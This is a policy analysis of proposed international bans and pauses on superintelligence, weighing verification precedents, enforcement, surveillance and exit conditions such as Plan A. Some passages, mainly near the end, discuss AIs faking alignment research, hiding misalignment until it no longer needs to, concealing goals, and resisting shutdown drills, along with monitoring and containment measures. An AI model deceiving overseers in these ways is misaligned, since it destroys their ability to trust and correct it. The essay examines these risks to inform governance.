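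Cryptography is a less encouraging precedent. Until 1996 the United States controlled strong encryption as a munition. In 1995 supporters of the encryption program PGP published its source code as a book, because the rules on exporting software didn't stop anyone from mailing a book abroad. AI methods can be printed just as easily. Anyone could run encryption on a home computer, so a ban could still work better for AI than it did for encryption, but only while AI needs equipment that governments can find.

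The ban might also stop work that the proposers want. Bengio's Scientist AI would need new training methods, and some researchers hope to replace neural networks with systems whose behaviour they can verify with proofs. Both could fall into a restricted category. The draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations and other activities that officials consider safe, but a treaty meant to provide time for this research should protect it explicitly.

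### Nuclear safeguards as a test

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models IAEA safeguards as having roughly a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, and infers from this a 10% chance of missing secret enrichment. That inference is optimistic, because finding an undeclared plant is much harder than noticing that uranium is missing from a store.

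Nuclear inspectors checking declared facilities have missed undeclared ones. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site while scientists worked on a weapons programme in other buildings there. Inspectors uncovered most of the programme only after Iraq lost the war. In 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA gained wider rights to visit undeclared places, take samples and use intelligence from governments.

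North Korea is a different kind of failure because detecting a problem did not stop its weapons program. In 1992, the IAEA's samples contradicted the country's account of how much plutonium it had produced. North Korea refused a special inspection, later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions did not make it give up its weapons.

AI chips are easier to control than uranium because few countries can make them and they age quickly. In other ways, AI is harder to control. The computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year, while the enriched uranium needed for a bomb does not, and a trained model can be copied. Inspectors can also wipe up uranium particles with a cloth years later, but a computer that has finished an illegal training run looks the same as any other.

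### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention is a harsher test because so many people kept the secret. The programme employed tens of thousands, many of them at institutes that supposedly made vaccines and other civilian products. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The West learned the programme's scale only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

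A large secret programme survived for about 15 years, despite a fatal accident and foreign suspicions. A secret AI project would have to be exposed far sooner, so this case should worry anyone who expects whistleblowers to act quickly enough.

But the convention had no inspectors, and a Soviet scientist who wanted to report a violation risked prison and could hardly leave the country. The MIRI draft includes inspections, secure ways to report, and asylum for informants' families. Large AI sites also use far more electricity than a laboratory. AI research is a closer parallel because, like biological research, it needs little space and often looks the same whether its purpose is legal or not.

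### What happens after a violation

The MIRI draft sets out a series of responses:

1. A state raises its concern. The accused state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. The Executive Council can order a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime.
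3. The council can require more monitoring or make the violator give up chips.
4. States can impose sanctions, freeze assets, ban visas or go to the UN Security Council.
5. As a last resort, a state can take what the draft calls Protective Actions, such as sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing its chips or bombing the site.

A state that uses force must publicly explain its purpose, name its targets and say what would make it stop. It may not take territory or try to change the government. The council reviews each action afterwards.

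The explanation and the inspection could take six days, which is quick for diplomacy, but 10,000 H100s could finish five banned training runs in that time. The draft lets states act sooner in an emergency, so they would deliberate least about the most dangerous cases.

The second step has a worse problem. A challenge inspection needs the council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The earlier draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* avoids this by letting a majority of a 15-member council approve inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention also gives an accused state no right to refuse, although no state has ever used its challenge inspections. A state whose request was vetoed could still rely on its own spies and, as a last resort, its own weapons.

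A false alarm could be as dangerous as a missed violation. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a country is hiding a large cluster, and that an alarm goes off in 80% of cases where there is a cluster and 10% of cases where there isn't. If the alarm goes off, the probability that there is a cluster is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. That easily justifies an inspection, but not an air strike.

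Using force can also leave the attacker knowing less about the program it attacked. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A trained model could be even harder to track after an attack because it would be easier to move.

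Iran and Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The draft says that members won't treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation, but a government whose data centre has just been bombed might still treat it as one. Between the United States and China, a threat to bomb is believable mainly if the leaders making it expect superintelligence to kill everyone anyway. Otherwise, the other side may doubt the threat and continue its AI development.

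It would help to have a response stronger than sanctions but short of missile strikes. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's large clusters, and chips that need regular approval from several countries. These would be much safer than bombs, but hackers would try to take control of them, and a government could threaten to use them in a trade dispute. A temporary shutdown that two or more parties had to approve would reduce both dangers, though the accused country would need to have given up its veto beforehand.

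### Surveillance and the concentration of power

Strong enforcement could be dangerous too. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of his 28 measures for political repression, suppressing legitimate research or spying on people. The agreement would have officials interview AI researchers and track their jobs and whereabouts. His list also includes scanning everything people ask AI models, to catch anyone using them for banned research.

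That last measure would amount to mass surveillance, even if software did the reading. If people sent a billion messages a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000, officials would have to deal with 100,000 innocent messages every day. Many companies already scan for dangerous requests, but they don't have to prove to a foreign inspector that they have scanned everything.

The proposals include several safeguards. The 16-chip limit exempts nearly all private individuals. Inspectors can't take data from a training site, and the secure computer shows them only whether a company has complied. A researcher's own government may supervise interviews. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, should approve searches. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

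Most of these safeguards protect people and companies from foreign inspectors. They do less to protect citizens from their own government, which could label a critic's work as banned research. Foreign inspectors might not object, because harsh policing would look like good compliance. An independent court of appeal for researchers would help in some countries, but probably not in those where the risk is greatest.

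The agreement would also give two governments a lot of power over everyone else. Other members would have to accept inspections and limits on chips, while the United States and China could veto any change. In the earlier draft, the council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, and most decisions would need only a majority. That is fairer, but the agreement can't work without the United States and China, and they might refuse to join on those terms.

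Supporters can reply that a race would concentrate power even more, in whichever company, government or AI came out ahead. That is a good argument for accepting inspections of large data centres, of which there are perhaps a thousand, but it becomes weaker as the search widens. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that could house 100 H100s, and millions of ordinary commercial buildings use as much electricity as those chips would. If the limits on research fail, governments will have to choose between searching those buildings and accepting that they can no longer enforce the ban.

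## Deciding when the prohibition can end

A ban gets harder to enforce as chips and methods improve, so governments should decide how it can end while they can still enforce it. Lifting it too early may let somebody build a system that nobody can control, but never lifting it would deny people whatever a safe superintelligence could have done for them, and the harm from the delay would keep growing.

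| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | How the ban could end too early | How it could last forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety and control; public support | Someone declares a consensus that doesn't exist | A few sceptical scientists or a frightened public hold out |
| *A Narrow Path* | Presumably the member governments | 20 years, and a working science of intelligence | The 20 years run out before the science is ready | Governments keep renewing the ban |
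| MIRI agreement | The Executive Council, by consensus | A long record of solving alignment problems | A member leaves | A member vetoes the end |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Countries that agreed on the compute cap, and national regulators | A guaranteed limit on risk and proof of control | Regulators accept an optimistic estimate | Nobody can supply the guarantee |
| American bill | Congress and the president | None needed | A new majority repeals it for unrelated reasons | Nobody has to review it |

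### Consensus and consent

The Statement has the shortest rule. In the full text that Hardin gives, the prohibition stays in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by November 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. A short text attracts signatures, but a government applying it would have to decide which scientists to include and how many must agree.

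That choice could determine the result. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most respondents therefore put the chance below 10%. A government that accepted a majority as a consensus could have claimed one two years before the Statement existed.

Biologists once ended a moratorium by consensus. In July 1974 a group of them asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under containment rules. It turned out well, but many of the people who made the decision wanted to do the experiments. The conflict of interest is worse in AI, where many leading experts own shares in the companies a ban would hold back.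 A regular secret ballot would help, with the threshold for ending the ban fixed in advance and separate results for scientists with no stake in the outcome.

Public support is easier to measure but less stable. Only 5% of Americans polled by the Future of Life Institute in 2025 supported fast, unregulated development, according to a comment under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). A recession or a promised cancer cure could raise that number without making superintelligence safer. Companies can also now influence opinion through their chatbots. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, warns in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that subtle chatbot bias could swing elections without anyone noticing. American voters also can't consent for people in other countries, such as Nigeria, who would face the same risk.

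### Twenty years and a science of intelligence

Phase 2 of ControlAI's plan is meant to produce better evidence. In *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti says he wants researchers to find the level at which AI becomes dangerous, so that developers can stop a safe distance below it, just as engineers set a bridge's load limit below the weight it can bear.

Most benchmarks mainly compare one AI with another, so Miotti would start by giving AI the same tasks as remote workers and recording where it fails. It is more useful for a government to know that a model can do 80% of a salesperson's job than that it beat a rival by two points. Researchers would build a general theory from such results, then write formal specifications of what an AI must never do. They might at first prove only that the core parts of a system obey these specifications under stated conditions,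 such as limited compute and no internet access. GUARD, an international laboratory, would do the research that is too risky for companies and share the results with member states once it had shown those results were safe.

Miotti wants the theory first because people couldn't learn from a failure that affected all of humanity, but a theory doesn't guarantee safety either. American physicists understood nuclear reactions well in 1954, yet they overlooked how one form of lithium would react in the Castle Bravo bomb. They expected about 6 megatons and got 15, more than a safety factor of two would have covered.

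The summary of *A Narrow Path* calls for the controls to hold for 20 years, and Miotti describes success as powerful AI that remains a tool, without superintelligence. Finishing Phase 2 would therefore not have to end the ban. Setting a date to decide whether to continue the ban is safer than setting a date for it to expire. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a useful model. It required its members to meet after 25 years and decide whether to continue it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

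### Vetoes, guarantees and repeals

Scher and colleagues would keep the halt until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions for ending it include an alignment field that has been solving problems for years, agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single globally monitored development project. Leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

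Since the Executive Council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place after the other was satisfied. The International Whaling Commission's pause on commercial whaling has persisted in a similar way. The commission voted for the pause in 1982 and promised to review it by 1990. Its scientists then developed a method for setting safe catch limits, which the commission accepted in 1994. But lifting the pause takes a three-quarters majority, which has never been reached, and Japan left in 2019 to resume hunting. An AI halt that continued after its exit conditions were met would also give members a reason to leave.

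Aguirre would raise the compute cap for developers who can guarantee that the risk is low enough. Testing alone can't provide that guarantee. If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the chance of catastrophe is below one in a million would therefore take about three million trials, and nobody can run even one in which a superintelligence is free to take over. The guarantee would have to come mostly from mathematical proof, which holds only if its assumptions are true.

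Pressure can also distort risk estimates. Before the Challenger disaster in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it closer to one in 100. Two shuttles were lost in 135 flights. A regulator should get its estimates from people whose careers don't depend on ending the prohibition.

The ban that Sanders and Casar propose is permanent in that it has no end date, but a later Congress could repeal it. Even the constitutional prohibition of alcohol lasted less than 14 years. The ban would be harder to reverse if the United States also secured the worldwide agreement that the bill calls for. Lawmakers could improve the bill by requiring the new agency's scientific advisers to report regularly on whether anyone had learned to control superintelligence.

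### Plan A

The AI Futures Project doesn't think a complete halt would last. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario of what it thinks should happen, in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A* describes most of the steps:

1. The United States and China declare their chips, pause new training and move the chips to data centres that both can inspect.
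2. From the early 2030s, they raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. Developers publish their research, and a consortium decides which methods are too dangerous to use.
3. In the mid-2030s, they pause at AI that matches top human experts. It runs in guarded data centres with connections so slow that stealing a model over them would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor it.
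4. Billions of these AIs work on alignment. The pause continues for as long as they haven't solved it.
5. Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, they give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Human governments still make policy. Superintelligence comes soon afterwards.

This would hardly feel slow. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the economy doubles about once a year.

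The main reason to move ahead at all is that arms agreements tend to break down. Russia suspended the last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. *A short summary of AI 2040* adds that a longer pause gives secret projects more time. Kokotajlo argues that legal developers can stay ahead of such a project only if they keep advancing. Still, he and his colleagues give their plan, or something like it, only a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Given those odds, it is hard to imagine scientists reaching the consensus that the Statement requires.

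Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects the criticisms. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the whole scenario implausible because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Ramez Naam calls the controls a recipe for authoritarianism and says they violate at least the spirit of American constitutional rights to free speech and privacy from searches. Others doubt that China would sign a deal that left it behind.

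Nate Soares of MIRI expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers, but he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that convinces leaders to shut everything down. For those who want AI to remain a tool, the last step is the biggest problem, because an AI that can overrule a president on nuclear weapons has become a successor in at least one important respect, and no later government could easily take that power back.

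### Safety research without the strongest systems

The economist Maxwell Tabarrok, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, asks what anyone could have learned about making Anthropic's Mythos safe if AI development had stopped in 2023. It's a fair question, because some failures appear only in capable agents. But a halt today would leave researchers with much better models to study than they had in 2023.

Those models could also do some of the research. Scher and colleagues note that a now-disbanded team at OpenAI had this aim and that it is a key focus of a team at Anthropic. They cite a plan from the safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris in which AIs that might be misaligned do as much work in one year as humanity would in ten. The MIRI treaty would leave existing models available for such research, but the British bill might make it a crime to let agents devise training methods without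 approval at each stage.

Somebody then has to judge the results, and the AI might not be honest about them. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that early AIs doing research might fake alignment work, so the plan would first use them to develop AI that people can trust with the main research. That step is also hard to check. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo points out that an agent that knew it was misaligned might hide this until it no longer needed to, so good test results could be misleading.

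People might also ignore sound advice. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 exercises, most of which act out a race to superintelligence. In one, the AIs at several companies warned that they probably couldn't align the next generation and recommended a pause, but the chief executives told them to go faster. People played the AIs too, so the exercise is evidence of how executives might behave under pressure, not of how AIs would.

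Whether to use AI for alignment research depends on how much it speeds up the work and how much danger it adds. Suppose that each year there is a chance *r* of solving alignment, *c* of the agreement collapsing and *d* of losing control of the AIs doing the research. The chance that the solution comes first is roughly *r* ÷ (*r* + *c* + *d*). The figures below are invented.

| Path | Solve alignment | Agreement collapses | Lose control | Chance that the solution comes first |
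|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt, with people doing the research | 2% a year | 5% a year | 0% | 29% |
| Plan A, if AI makes research five times as fast | 10% a year | 5% a year | 2% a year | 59% |
| Plan A, if AI doesn't help | 2% a year | 5% a year | 2% a year | 22% |

Plan A therefore depends on expert-level AI doing sound alignment research and on people recognising that it is sound. Kokotajlo thinks people alone would probably need more than a decade for this research, but a billion aligned AIs thinking 100 times as fast might need only a few years. Scher and colleagues accept that a cautious developer might succeed this way, but call it an irresponsible gamble. They worry that an AI weak enough to be safe will be too weak to solve the problem, and that a stronger one might not be safe.

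Some supporters of a long halt would use the time to make people more intelligent. In the discussion under the scenario *AI 2040*, one of its authors replies that raising the intelligence of the whole population is almost impossible within 30 years.

Research under a ban cannot fully test whether a method that works on weak AI will still work on AI that could take over. But researchers could practise making such predictions on weaker models. They could develop a safety method on one model, seal a prediction of how it would work on a model trained with ten times the compute, and then train that model. The range that MIRI would allow under supervision, from 10^22 to 10^24 operations, has room for two such steps. A few dozen correct predictions would be a better reason to lift a ban than opinions, however many people shared them.

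### A sudden leap after the pause

A pause can also make the next race faster. Plan A restricts new software from about 2030 but lets the world's stock of chips keep growing. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then building large wooden structures inside the city to study the fire. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make runaway self-improvement about five times as fast.

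| If the deal breaks down in | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of self-improvement | A process that would have taken a year takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | 14 hours |

Methods would also accumulate. Companies would have to publish even the methods they were forbidden to use, so anyone who violated the prohibition could adopt them all at once.

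Davidson accepts that this hardly matters to someone who is 99% sure that a race would kill everyone. But if the risk is nearer 10%, because a shortage of chips would keep self-improvement slow, the extra chips could cause the intelligence explosion the plan is supposed to prevent.

The AI Futures Project proposes letting rivals destroy each other's new chips. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, where they would need regular permission from China to keep running, and China would put its own in Canada under the same arrangement with the United States. Davidson doubts that either side could detect cheating and respond within days, or would want to. If China responded to American cheating, it would have to give up its own new data centres too. Its computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth, because the older chips that both sides kept in storage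 are mostly American. Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval, though this conflicts with the goal of keeping people in control.

His preferred alternative is to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that turned out to be safer, but destroying chips that the economy depended on would be very hard. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with this version, though he sees advantages in his own. His reasons are that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, that new kinds of AI bring more surprises than larger ones, and that spare compute lets developers use safer designs that are ten times less efficient.

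A prohibition has a milder form of the same problem. The MIRI agreement restricts research on new methods, but it lets factories keep making chips under supervision. If the world's stock of chips grew by 10% a year, it would be nearly seven times as large after 20 years, and by the same estimate, self-improvement would be almost four times as fast. At 30% a year, self-improvement would be 39 times as fast. Scher and colleagues admit that a state that broke the agreement could move quickly with existing chips. If the coalition scrapped the chips and the factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would lose much of the AI they use now.

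Limiting the number of chips would be a reasonable compromise. When the ban ends, governments could also raise the compute cap gradually and stop if a model did something unexpected. If they raised the cap threefold a year, it would go from MIRI's limit to Aguirre's in just over six years. They would also need to account for better methods, because tripling the compute while using methods that are three times as efficient has the same effect as a ninefold increase in compute.

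### A checklist for lifting the ban

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests that supporters and opponents of a slowdown agree in advance on events that would justify one, such as unemployment above 25%. Mowshowitz doubts that people would honour the deal, since they have ignored earlier red lines. Governments could still use the idea to decide when to end a ban, ideally choosing the tests before anyone has a nearly finished superintelligence to sell.

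An outsider could ask a government the questions below. A government that can't answer the ones marked "not yet" has no evidence of safety on those points, however well it answers the rest.

| Question | What to look for | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Do independent scientists agree that it is safe? | Secret ballots with a threshold set in advance | Yes |
| Does the public agree? | Repeated polls in many countries that mention both benefits and risks | Yes |
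| Can developers predict what a model will be able to do? | Sealed forecasts that turn out to be right | Yes |
| Can reviewers recognise bad safety research? | Tests in which some of the studies have hidden flaws | Yes, on a small scale |
| Can governments stop the next step if it goes wrong? | Regular shutdown drills, and a limit on unused chips | Partly; drills can't include a superintelligence that resists |
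| Has anyone built up a secret stock of chips or methods? | Audits, intelligence reports and protected whistleblowers | Partly; a careful state could hide some |
| Does the AI have hidden goals? | Auditors who find goals that others have planted in a model | **Not yet**, for goals that nobody planted |
| Will safety methods that work on weaker AI work on superintelligence? | A theory that has correctly predicted each earlier step | **Not yet** |
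| Is the chance of catastrophe below the agreed limit? | A proof whose assumptions outsiders have tried and failed to break | **Not yet** |
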